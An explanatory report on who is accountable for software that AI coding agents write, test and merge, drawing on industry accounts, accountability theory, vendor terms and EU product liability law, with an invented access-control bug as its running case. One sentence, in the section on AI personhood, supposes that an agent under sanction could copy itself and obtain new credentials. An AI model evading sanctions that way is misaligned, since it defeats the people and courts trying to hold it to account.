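# Who Is Accountable for Software That AI Agents Write and Test

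## How coding agents build, test and release software

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and tests, and submits changes to software with little or no step-by-step direction. Coding agents went from research papers to everyday tools in about a year. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that agents leave, and estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of them had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. The estimate is rough because users can switch off many of those traces. Some teams now let agents test and approve software as well as write it, so their programs can reach users without any person having read the code.

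A party is accountable for software when it must explain and justify its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For decades, the software profession could assume that the person who approved a program was able to read it, and much of what engineers meant by answering for their work depended on this assumption. The easiest way to see where it fails is to follow a single change from the first request to the day customers use it.

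### A change in the hands of a human team

Source code is the text that programmers write in a programming language. Other programs turn it into instructions for a computer. A company keeps a product's source code in a shared code base and updates it through changes, each a set of edits that adds a feature or fixes a bug.

A hypothetical company sells software that controls who can access its customers' computer systems. The customers hire contractors, whose accounts expire on a set date. Projects overrun, so one customer asks for a way for managers to extend a contractor's access.

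In a human team, a programmer picks up the request and starts a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished edits don't affect anyone else's work. She writes a function, a named piece of a program that does one job, and then writes some tests for it. A test runs the new code on a chosen case and compares the result with the one she expects. For example, a test might extend an account to 30 June and check that it still opens on 29 June.

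When she is satisfied, she opens a pull request, which asks the team to accept her branch into the shared code base. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, her colleagues then see her description of the change, the discussion so far, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows what she altered in each file. They can comment on the diff line by line.

The automated checks run on a server, a practice called continuous integration. The server builds the program with the new change and runs the tests, usually including the old ones in case the change has broken something that used to work. It may also scan for security faults and untidy formatting. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, a change that passes every check is ready for review by a team member or for merging, while if a check fails, something in the change may have caused it.

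The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author examines the change and approves or rejects it. Many teams have the hosting site enforce this. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists the common conditions as at least one approving review from another collaborator and all checks passing. The site disables the merge button until the pull request meets them. It records the approval, but not how long or how carefully the reviewer read the change.

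Merging accepts a change into the shared code base, and deployment puts the new version into production, the live system that customers use. In some teams, a person decides when a release is ready to deploy. In others, merging triggers deployment automatically. GitHub, for example, sells a service that can build and test every pull request and deploy the merged ones to production. So even before agents arrived, a team could automate everything after the merge, but people still had to write and review the code.

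### The same change in the hands of an agent

Robbes and colleagues define a coding agent as a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a description of the task. The model outputs text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as one to open a file, change some lines or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, in some set-ups only after the user gives permission. It then adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop stops when the model outputs a message saying that the task is finished.

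For the contractor request, the agent might search the code base for the files that deal with accounts, write the function, and revise it until it compiles and passes the tests. If no tests exist, it may write those too. The programmer in a human team can also revise her work until the tests pass, but she has usually formed her own view of what the function is for. The agent uses test results as one of its main guides, and they may come from tests that it wrote from the same one-line request as the code.

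How much people take part in the process depends on what they let the agent do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a range of delegated authority, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. They note that broad authority does not imply skill, since a user can give a weak model powerful credentials. A cautious developer approves every edit and command, while one who delegates fully sets the harness to approve every action automatically and checks the result when the work is done.

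That is the first point where a person may drop out of the process, and the pull request has several more. By default, when GitHub's own agent, Copilot, pushes changes to a pull request, certain automated workflows don't run until a person has inspected the changes and pressed a button, because those workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that a team can switch this step off. It also sets out a sensible rule that where a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the work cannot give one, and another reviewer must.

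Agents can also handle the back-and-forth after a review. Osmani reports in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) that the team at Anthropic that builds the coding agent Claude Code commonly has an agent deal with failed checks, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's changes. The pull request may therefore have progressed by the time its author returns to it.

Hosting sites long reserved the approval of changes for people. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that an approval from its AI reviewer can count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular files. Once they turn it on, a repository that requires one approval can accept a change that only Copilot has reviewed. Review by agents was common by around that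 time. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of respondents to a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

Some teams now try to minimise human involvement. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the team looks for the smallest amount of human review time that does not increase incidents or reverts, which are changes the team has to undo. This is a reasonable target for a team short of time, but it means the team judges review by the faults that surface afterwards and does not count those that have yet to surface.

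### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

The fullest public account of a team working this way is *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), written by an engineer at OpenAI in February 2026. It describes a product that the company built under its own rule that people would write none of the code. The team started from an empty code base in late August 2025. Lopopolo reports that five months later it held about a million lines, all written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including the tests, the set-up of the automated checks, the documentation and the team's internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, had steered Codex through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, and some outside were trying an early version. The team estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken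 by hand, but there is no hand-written version to compare it with.

An engineer on this team describes a task in ordinary language and starts the agent. Codex makes the change, reviews it, asks other agents for more reviews, responds to their comments, and repeats the process until the agent reviewers approve. "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to," Lopopolo writes, and the agents often merge their own work. From a single prompt, Codex can reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, write a fix, record a second video of the fix working, open the pull request, repair any failed build and merge. It consults a person only when judgement is required.

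The team also lets few conditions block a merge. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so correcting a mistake takes less time than waiting to prevent it. Lopopolo concedes that the same practice would be irresponsible in a team with low output. The argument also depends on later changes being able to fix the mistakes, which is not true of all mistakes.

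People were still involved. In a later interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review now happened after the merge, when engineers looked at a sample of the code to work out where the agents were struggling. A person still cut the release branch, which fixes the version that will ship, and a person had to approve a smoke test, a quick trial of the app, before it went out to users. The interview's full headline includes "0% human review", which is an overstatement. The team had stopped requiring someone to look at a change before it joined the code base.

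By April 2026, some teams had also stopped assigning tasks to agents themselves. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, describe Symphony, a system that monitors a team's list of open tasks and assigns an agent to each one. Product managers and designers can request a feature without touching the code, and they get back a review packet that includes a video of the feature running in the real product. The person who judges the result may therefore have seen the feature work but be unable to read its code. Agents also file new tasks when they notice other possible improvements. People evaluate and schedule these tasks, and agents often carry them out. On some teams at OpenAI, the number of merged pull requests rose sixfold in three weeks.

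All of this comes from a company reporting on its own product, which it built with a tool it sells. Lopopolo's essay gives the number of lines and pull requests but not the number of faults. Lopopolo does warn against assuming that the results carry over to others without similar investment, since the team had built the code base around the agent from the first day. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after it until they wrote their standards down as rules and set agents to enforce them. The team does not yet know how well such a code base remains coherent over years.

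The team learned a lesson that bears directly on accountability, which is that an agent works only from what it can reach while it runs. A decision the team made in a chat thread, or an unwritten rule that every experienced colleague knows, has no effect on the code until someone writes it down where the agent will find it. Lopopolo's team learned many of its own unwritten rules by watching Codex break them. For instance, when a network call without a time limit set off an alarm, Lopopolo had Codex fix the call and add a rule to the documentation that all such calls must have one. This method works well where the first breach of a rule does little harm.

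### An invented example: the revived account

Return to the invented company and its contractors. An engineer there asks a coding agent to let managers extend contractors' access, including access that has recently run out. The agent writes this function, given here in simplified form:

```
function extend_access(manager, contractor, new_end_date):
    if manager is not contractor.manager:
        refuse("Only the contractor's own manager can do this")
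    if new_end_date is not in the future:
        refuse("Choose a later date")
    contractor.end_date = new_end_date
    contractor.status = "active"
    save(contractor)
```

The first two conditions reject the wrong manager and any date that has already passed. The next two lines set the new date and enable the account, so that a contractor whose account has expired can log in again.

The agent also writes four tests. The first two check that a current contractor's end date changes and that a contractor whose access expired last week can log in again. The other two check that the system rejects a request from another department's manager and a request with a date in the past. All four pass, along with every older test in the code base. The company does not require human review, and nobody there reads the diff. The change is merged and released to customers.

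An account in this system can be off because it expired or because the customer revoked it for the contractor's misconduct. An extension must never reactivate a revoked account. People at the company know this rule, but nobody told the agent, and it appears in neither the request nor the tests. The line that sets the status to "active" runs for both kinds of account. Two more lines near the top of the function, refusing any account with the status "revoked", would have prevented what follows.

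Some weeks later, a manager at one of the customers extends access for a whole project team at once. The list still includes a contractor whose account the customer revoked when it dismissed them for misconduct. The function reactivates the account. The former contractor logs in with the old password and takes customer records.

The product in this example is similar to real ones. Willison reported in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that StrongDM, whose AI team works under the rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", was using agents to build software that helps manage user permissions.

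In the hypothetical case, the engineer typed a short request and didn't read any of the code. The company sold the feature, another firm supplied the agent that wrote it, and the manager at the customer used it in a way the product allowed. Who is accountable for the outcome, and on what basis?

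## What it means to be accountable for software

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor, which must explain and justify its conduct and may face consequences, and a forum, which questions and judges that conduct. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union, but the definition fits a software company fairly well. The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum is whoever can demand an account from it, such as a boss, a court, an auditor or a journalist.

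In the contractor example, the customer whose records were stolen is one forum, and the company that sold the access software is the actor. The company has to say what happened. The customer can ask why extending an account let a dismissed contractor back in, decide the answer isn't good enough, and cancel the contract. The engineer who typed the request owes a separate explanation to a manager, and the company may also have to answer to a court or a regulator. These forums want different information and judge by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

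Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences don't have to follow, and they can be as informal as a damaged reputation. A company that publishes all its code is transparent, but it isn't accountable until someone can question it about that code. Control also differs from accountability, because an automated check can block an agent's faulty change without anyone explaining or justifying anything. People also use "accountable" to praise a conscientious organisation, but Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates that sense from the relation between an actor and the forum it answers to.

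### Cause, role, blame and liability

The word "responsible" has several other meanings that people confuse with accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes them, drawing on the philosophers of law H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg. Different parties can be responsible for the same incident in different senses.

Many things caused the theft. The agent wrote the line that sets an account to "active", the customer's manager extended a whole list of accounts, and the former contractor logged in. Identifying these causes does not settle who should answer for the theft.

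A role carries duties regardless of who caused the harm. Suppose the company had named a product manager as the owner of the access feature, and she was on leave when the change went out. She didn't cause the harm, but her job includes dealing with the feature's failures, and the customer will expect to hear from her.

Blame requires fault. On Feinberg's analysis, a person is at fault for a harm if their act caused it, if the act made harm inappropriately likely, through intent or negligence, and if the harm was of the kind the act made likely. The former contractor easily meets all three conditions. Within the company, the best candidate for blame may be a director who ended human review for code that controls access without having anyone write down the access rules. A change then broke an unwritten rule, and the director's decision had made that likely.

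Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. Here it would most likely fall on the company, which under some product liability laws can be liable even if it was not at fault. When one programmer wrote, checked and sold a program, that person could have caused the harm, been responsible for preventing it, deserved the blame and been legally liable.

### Control and knowledge

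The two classic conditions for blame are control and knowledge. A person must have been able to influence what happened, and must have known, or been able to find out, what their action might lead to. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the person must have acted freely, which can count as part of control.

The engineer at the access company had some control, since they could have read the diff or asked for a reviewer. The knowledge condition is harder to judge, because the engineer may well have known that a revoked account must stay closed but didn't know that the new function could open one. Ignorance only excuses people who could not have known, though, and the engineer could probably have found the problem by reading the function, which is eight lines long.

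Not knowing about a particular line of code is a better excuse when there is more code to know. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI let its agents produce changes faster than the engineers could attend to them, so it would be harsh to blame one of those engineers for not knowing about a given line. But somebody chose that pace, and whether that person is to blame depends on what they knew about the risks.

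### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied them to machine learning. Each barrier also seems relevant to code written by AI agents, though neither work dealt with such agents.

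The barrier of many hands arises because software has so many contributors that the people closest to a failure are often not the ones who made the decisions behind it. Separate groups write separate modules, which depend on other companies' programs and on hardware. Using a coding agent adds the firm that trained the model and whoever built the harness to these contributors. It also lets one engineer do work that used to take a team, leaving fewer people who know anything about the code.

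Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the most morally adequate. It works poorly for agent-written code, because the person most involved in a faulty line may have contributed only one sentence. Customers and courts will probably turn to the company as a whole.

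Nissenbaum's next barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard of programming, for which nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. If developers know that their tumour detector is right 94 per cent of the time, they can say they expected its errors. Companies will be tempted to say that coding agents, too, just make mistakes now and then. That would be a poor defence in the case of the revived account, since the agent did what it was asked to do and nobody had told it the rule. Cooper and colleagues also point out that new tools can turn an excusable bug into a negligent one. Once an agent can write a test for revoked accounts in seconds, a company has less excuse for never having asked for one.

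People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Once they have blamed the computer, they stop looking for the people responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is most tempting when a computer does a job that an accountable person used to do, and when people treat it like a person. Coding agents meet both conditions, so the first answer will often be "the AI wrote that part." Companies can still be held responsible, however. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misrepresentations.

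The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability in the licence terms. Agent-written software can come with two sets of these terms, one from the agent vendor and one from the seller, and the customer may have to bear the loss. Cooper and colleagues add that companies cite trade secrets when they refuse independent audits, so a customer can end up with neither compensation nor an explanation of what went wrong.

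### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody meets the conditions for blame for what some machines do. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either responsible, and called the result a responsibility gap.

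In Matthias's account, a traditional coder writes a program line by line and can explain how it works, and an observer can follow the explanation and check it. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the program instead. Matthias describes the programmer's new role as creator of "software organisms", whose exact code she doesn't know and can't check for errors.

Coding agents put machine-generated code in the same place, but that code is ordinary source code. It stays as it is until someone changes it, and anyone who knows the programming language can read it. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct what a program stores in explicit symbols. By that standard, the model behind the agent is opaque, but people can inspect and correct the function that revived the account. A responsibility gap would arise only where people were unable to check the code, not where they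 chose not to.

Matthias would also count cases where supervision is impossible for economic reasons as responsibility gaps. A company could then create a gap just by producing more code than it can afford to check, even though it could have released less. In writing on coding agents, a "responsibility vacuum" is a related condition in which nobody has both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to understand it.

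Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, expects the blame to land on the wrong person. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two junior pilots, who had mostly flown planes in which pilots monitor the automation, had to take over amid confusing alarms. They lost control, and the crash killed all 228 people on board. American headlines focused on the pilots. One typical report explained only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

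Elish doesn't think every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer rather than the operators, who had no way to see the fault. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones are more likely right after a well-publicised accident, when the person nearest to it seems to have had a chance to stop it.

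A reviewer who approves agent-written changes is in that position. The reviewer may have had dozens of other changes to approve that day, but the hosting site records their name, which makes them easy to identify after a breach. The contractor example has no reviewer, so the blame might fall on the engineer, or on the customer's manager for extending a whole list without checking it. Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it is still a hypothesis that blame falls this way with coding agents. The hypothesis is compatible with Matthias's responsibility gap, which concerns who deserves blame rather than who gets it.

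### Can the agent itself be accountable?

A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces, declares that "a computer can never be held accountable". Applied to coding agents, the argument for this runs as follows:

1. An accountable party must be able to face consequences that give it a reason to behave well.
2. A coding agent cannot face such consequences.
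3. An accountable party must have standing before a forum, so that the forum can identify it, summon it and hold it to a duty to answer.
4. A coding agent has no such standing.
5. Therefore a coding agent cannot be the accountable party.

Under Bovens's definition, a party must be able to face consequences and have standing to be accountable. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that punishment can't carry weight for AI systems because they have no humanlike bodies or feelings. On standing, it notes that no AI system yet has legal personhood. An agent can output an explanation of its code, but it has no obligation to the customer and nothing to lose if the explanation is bad. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that some person is accountable instead, and it's possible that nobody is, as Matthias feared.

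The law treats companies as persons, even though they have no bodies or feelings either. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) observes that corporations, trusts and states have legal agency without consciousness, because legal personhood serves practical purposes such as organising liability. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Christian List tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like corporate entities, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents.

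*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) replies that a company's decisions trace back to people, whereas AI personhood could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". This doesn't settle the moral question, since List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that a group's responsibility is not reducible to that of its members. But it does bear on standing, because when a customer demands an explanation, a company can send a person who took part in its decisions, while a coding agent has no such person to send.

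In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute the claim that an AI cannot face consequences. They propose the A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run, which could hold money and computing power and be sued. Almost any goal takes resources, so the AIs running an A-corp would have a reason to avoid paying damages, whether or not they are conscious. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs A-corps because people often can't predict or monitor what their agents do. They compare relying on human liability alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for a murder by an employee but could never punish the employee.

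Copying makes it difficult to hold an AI system itself accountable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) asks which copy of a model would bear the legal duties when many copies are running. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), which favours making AI agents hold registered capital or insurance, concedes that an agent under sanction could copy itself and get new credentials. Arbel and colleagues answer that the law should identify the A-corp by a secure digital certificate, which its AI managers would guard because it controls their resources.

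That could work for AIs with stable, long-term goals, but a fine can't deter a coding agent that starts on a request and stops an hour later. Critics quoted in *Operational Agency* (2026) also warn of a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibility, and a company might well be tempted to put its riskiest code under an A-corp with little money. Arbel and colleagues would still allow the human owners to be held responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Coding agents can't face consequences as companies use them today, but new laws and different designs could change that.

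### Paying and explaining

A well-funded A-corp could compensate the customer for the stolen records even if no one could tell the customer how the theft became possible. People often confuse accountability with liability to compensate, but Nissenbaum urged her readers to keep them distinct. According to Cooper and colleagues, accountable parties step forward to answer, and liable parties to compensate the victims.

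Paying for a loss and explaining the fault that caused it can each happen without the other. An insurer can settle the claim without knowing what a revoked account is. The engineer could read eight lines and explain the fault in a minute, but probably couldn't cover the loss.

Making someone pay for harm has advantages. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for a range of harms to which many people contribute. It moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm, and gives them a reason to take care. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers engineer them to function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers the liability to another party. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that such arrangements fill a responsibility gap only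 where there is already an independent case for holding the group responsible. A promise to pay also doesn't help anyone understand the code, and the customer still needs to know whether other revoked accounts are open.

A full explanation has to cover both how the program reopened the account and why the company thought the change was fit to release. Someone who first opens the file after the theft can work out what the program did, but they can't justify releasing it, because the justification depends on the company's reasons at the time. Those reasons were that the tests had passed and that the company's rules didn't require anyone to check further.

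## Who answers for agent-written software under contracts and law

The company that sold the access software has a contract with the firm that supplies its coding agent and another with the customer that lost the records. The general law can override some terms in these contracts and also gives claims to people who signed neither.

### The terms of the coding tools

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared fourteen terms of service, licences and policies that govern nine AI coding tools, among them GitHub Copilot, Cursor and the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two researchers independently read the documents as they stood in February 2026 and sorted the clauses by subject: ownership, responsibility and liability, data use, and whether the wording anticipates automated or delegated use. For instance, OpenAI's terms state that users own the output and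 must evaluate it for accuracy, so the researchers filed the first statement under ownership and the second under responsibility. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

Under much the same terms, all nine providers give the user rights in the code and responsibility for whether it is correct and legal. Replit warns that its AI's code may be wrong or incomplete and accepts no liability for its accuracy. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, people use its services, including actions such as manipulating software, solely at their own risk. GitHub requires Copilot's users to make sure that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. OpenAI tells users to check the output, "including using human review as appropriate". A company that has banned human review might be in breach of that term, or it might argue that human review wasn't appropriate.

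The providers differ more on indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses if somebody sues it. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to indemnify them. The JetBrains clause extends to claims about the output, so a user whose agent-written code harms a third party might have to cover the toolmaker's losses as well as its own. OpenAI promises to indemnify its enterprise customers against some intellectual property claims about output, unless they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. That wouldn't help with a reactivated account. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Some of these documents are consumer terms, and a company buying agents for hundreds of engineers may negotiate better ones, so the study is a better guide to the standard terms than to what large firms sign.

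Treude considers this allocation coherent for an assistant that a person supervises closely. A programmer can read and judge a suggested line before accepting it. An agent may take dozens of steps between the request and the finished change, and under the terms, all of them count as the user's own use of the tool. The terms also assume that the user can check the result, which gets harder as agents produce more code. Treude suggests dividing responsibility among whoever starts the task, whoever approves the plan, whoever carries it out, and whoever merges or deploys the result. This is a proposal for research, and it does not specify how much each of them should answer for.

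In the contractor example, the standard allocation is easy to defend because the company knew the rule about revoked accounts and the vendor could not have known it. It is harder to defend when an agent ignores a clear instruction, because the user may have done everything the terms require. The terms also make the user responsible for work that a hosting site may record under the agent's name. Many developers see these terms only once, when they create an account.

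### The seller's terms with its customers

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone sells. Software sellers commonly disclaim warranties by supplying the product "as is" and cap the damages a customer can recover if it fails. Suppose the customer in the example pays $30,000 a year for the access software, the theft costs it $400,000, and the contract caps the seller's liability at one year's fees. Even if the customer proves that the seller broke the contract, it recovers at most $30,000 and bears the other $370,000.

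Courts don't enforce every such clause. In New York, for example, a clause that excludes liability or limits it to a nominal sum doesn't protect a party that was grossly negligent, which roughly means recklessly indifferent to the rights of others. A customer could argue that it is reckless to release code that no one has read in a product that controls access to other firms' systems. The seller would reply that the code had passed its tests. So the way a company makes its software can matter in a contract dispute even if the contract doesn't mention it.

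*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a Stanford Law School essay prompted by StrongDM's rule against human code review, argues that software contracts have not kept up with how software is now made. Sellers offer AI-built products on virtually the same terms they used when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. A clause that used to excuse flaws in the engineers' work now excuses sellers for having no engineers do that work.

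The essay finds a similar gap in disclosure. A vendor asked how it built its software may truthfully answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it, and the scores exceeded the vendor's threshold. Few buyers or auditors could evaluate that answer, since no industry standard defines a sufficient score and no audit method covers this way of working. A confident vendor could replace the usual disclaimer with a warranty tied to its test results. The essay reports that nobody has done so, because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as a liability the company took on voluntarily.

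The essay's broadest claim is that "Existing legal frameworks assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work." This is too broad even for contracts. A disclaimer usually protects the seller equally whether ten engineers read the code or none did, and by the essay's own account, nobody designed these clauses to describe how the software was made. OpenAI's term about human review fits the claim better. European product liability law fits it worst, because a claimant can win without showing that anyone failed to look at the work.

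### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm their defective products do to people, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It expressly includes software and covers products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive it replaces, which left the meaning of "product" uncertain for new technologies.

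Under the European Union's new product liability directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's own device or in the cloud. The text of source code alone does not count, because the EU classes it as information. The directive also excludes services as such, and software used over the internet can be hard to tell from a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a test based on who chooses the software, decides when to run it, enters the data and checks the output. Under this test, a manager who picks contractors from a list and extends their access is the user, so the access system would be a product.

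A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. It makes no difference whether employees or an agent wrote the code. The Stanford essay raises the question of whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller would be liable for a fault that no human saw, and the directive makes the seller liable. If the seller is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. The seller is also liable for defective components, including free open-source code that it built into the product, even where the volunteers who wrote that code are exempt.

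The agent vendor's position is less clear. The agent that wrote the access function is not a component, because a component has to be integrated into the product or connected with it. But the agent is itself software and therefore a product, so its vendor is a manufacturer. The European Law Institute gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to write firmware, the software built into a device, and the firmware then damages the device. The AI provider could be liable if its system was defective. In the contractor example, it would be hard to call the agent defective, since it did what the engineer asked.

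**Damage.** Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, have a right to compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things that people use exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes

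Compensation covers the financial consequences of these harms, such as lost income or the cost of restoring deleted files. A data leak does not count as destruction of data. Privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss (a loss of money without injury or property damage) do not give rise to a claim by themselves, though other laws may provide one.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can be expected to use it, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The European Law Institute points out that the claimant doesn't have to examine the code or compare it with a correct version, because the court can judge the software by how it behaves. A company whose engineers read every line is therefore as liable as one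 where nobody read any, if their products are equally unsafe. Warning buyers that no human had reviewed the code wouldn't help the seller, since warnings can't make a defective product safe.

Harm alone doesn't prove a defect, and the European Law Institute cautions that some errors in software are unavoidable. National courts will have to decide how much safety people can expect from software, and they may reach different answers.

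**Evidence.** The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive published by the Council of the EU (2024) acknowledges that an outsider knows much less than the manufacturer about how a product works. A claimant with a plausible case can therefore obtain relevant evidence that the company holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The court can also order the company to present it in an understandable form. For agent-written software, the evidence might include the original request, the diff, the test results and the agent's logs, but a company that didn't record why the agent made a change will have less to provide.

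The court presumes that a product was defective if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

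Another presumption applies to complex cases. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after the company has disclosed its evidence, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it may need someone who understands its product to do so.

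**Exemptions.** A company is not liable if it proves one of a few defences, such as that the defect came from complying with the law. Another defence is that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but this doesn't cover defects in updates the company controls. That limit matters for teams whose agents release changes every day. However, issuing an update does not in itself show that the earlier version was defective, so these teams needn't hold back a fix for fear of being sued.

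The defence most relevant to unread code is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the Council of the EU's text, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. In the contractor example, this defence would fail even if the company had chosen not to read the code, because anyone who knew the rule about revoked accounts could have seen the fault in eight lines of ordinary code.

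Neither a contract nor national law can exclude or cap the company's liability to an injured person. The company remains fully liable even if a third party, such as a hacker, exploited the defect. Its liability may be reduced if the injured person was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install a security update.

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from the months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Twelve other states had draft laws, and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

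The national laws will also differ. Covington (2025), another law firm, reported in an August 2026 update that nine states had chosen to keep the defence of undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft leaves it out. Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to produce new documents compiled from existing information. In Finland, courts could only order a company to present existing evidence, and couldn't enforce the order with a fine. A person trying to learn how an agent-built product failed may therefore be able to get more evidence in Denmark.

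### Negligence and the custom of the industry

Negligence law can cover some losses that the directive leaves out. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. Here it matters whether anyone looked at the code, because the court compares the company's conduct with that of a reasonable company.

Negligence law has no general rule that someone must read code before releasing it. American courts sometimes apply a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is careless if

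B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that it costs $50 to have an engineer read a change to the access rules, and that one such change in 2,000 contains a fault that the engineer would catch and that would otherwise cause a loss of $400,000. Reading then prevents an expected loss of $200 per change, so it is careless to skip it. If only one change in 20,000 contains such a fault, reading prevents an expected loss of $20, and skipping it is reasonable.

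These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate the probability. But the test suggests that the answer depends on the change. Releasing an unread change may be reasonable if it affects the colour of a button, but careless if it affects the rules on who can log in.

A claimant can also choose which missing precaution to base the claim on. The access company could have written down the rule that revoked accounts stay closed and asked the agent to test for it, which would have taken less work than reading every change. The company might then be negligent for failing to tell the agent the rule, even if a court accepted that nobody had to read the code. If the claimant relies on the missing review, they must show that it would probably have caught the fault, and a reviewer who didn't know the rule might have approved the function.

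Companies accused of negligence often point to what others in their industry do. If most firms that make security software have a person review each change, a firm that doesn't will have to justify its choice, particularly where a standard it has adopted requires code review. As more firms let agents review code, industry practice becomes weaker evidence against such a firm, and the firm may be able to show that what it did was normal.

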